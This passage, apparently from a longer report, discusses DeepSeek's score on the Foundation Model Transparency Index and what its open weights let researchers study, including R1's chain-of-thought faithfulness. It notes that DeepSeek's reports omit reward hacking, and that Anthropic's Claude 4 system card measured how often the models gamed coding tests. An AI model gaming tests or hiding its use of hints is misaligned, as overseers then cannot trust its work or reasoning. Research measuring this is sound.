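The main numerical rating comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, who score AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) gave DeepSeek 32 out of 100 in its first year on the index, below the 13-company average of 41. IBM scored highest, with 95, and Alibaba, which also releases open weights, scored 26. DeepSeek's score is based on R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so it doesn't cover the technical reports on V3.2 or V4.

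DeepSeek did not submit a report about itself, so the index team gathered the information and used an AI agent to search for anything the researchers had missed. The team did the same for five other companies, including Anthropic. A company that doesn't take part may lose points for facts it published somewhere obscure.

DeepSeek received its rating in a year when the average was low. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 and that companies are most opaque about training data and computing power. The fall is partly due to stricter indicators. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google but not DeepSeek, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The five companies with open weights did better on average than the eight without, but Stanford CRFM concludes that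 openness does not guarantee transparency, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were all in the bottom half.

The index measures disclosure across a company's whole business, including how it acquires data and monitors use, so DeepSeek's score of 32 doesn't measure how well it described R1's rewards. DeepSeek published more about those rewards than most: the formula, the algorithm's settings and the number of problems in each domain. Critics mainly object to missing information about the data. The commentary introduced by *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* lists training-data contamination and limited safety evaluations among the risks that the Nature paper overlooked. The complaint about safety evaluations seems too harsh for harmful content, which DeepSeek tested for in 50 languages, but it is fair for reward hacking.

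### What open weights make possible

DeepSeek released V3-Base, V3, R1-Zero and R1, so outsiders can compare a model before and after each kind of training. Liu and colleagues' study of V3-Base and Thaman's comparison of R1-Zero with V3 both depended on these releases. Helff and colleagues had to assume which of OpenAI's models were trained with RLVR. Researchers can also read R1's whole chain of thought, which allowed them to test whether R1 admits to using a hint.

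A downloaded model also has the advantage of staying the same. Young suspected that the hosted version of R1 had changed between two studies of its faithfulness, and a researcher with a local copy can rule that out. But running R1 locally takes a lot of hardware, and METR used a hosted copy.

DeepSeek's published method has also been useful to other researchers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on RL for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Much of the evidence on faulty verifiers comes from small models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek described in enough detail for others to use. These experiments show what can go wrong with rewards like R1's, but researchers can't determine from R1's weights what went wrong in its own training, because the weights contain no record of which answers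 earned a reward.

DeepSeek has continued to publish technical reports on its training methods, including V3.2's reward terms and V4's training stages, but these accounts don't mention reward hacking. By contrast, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report released with the models, includes measurements of how often they gamed coding tests.
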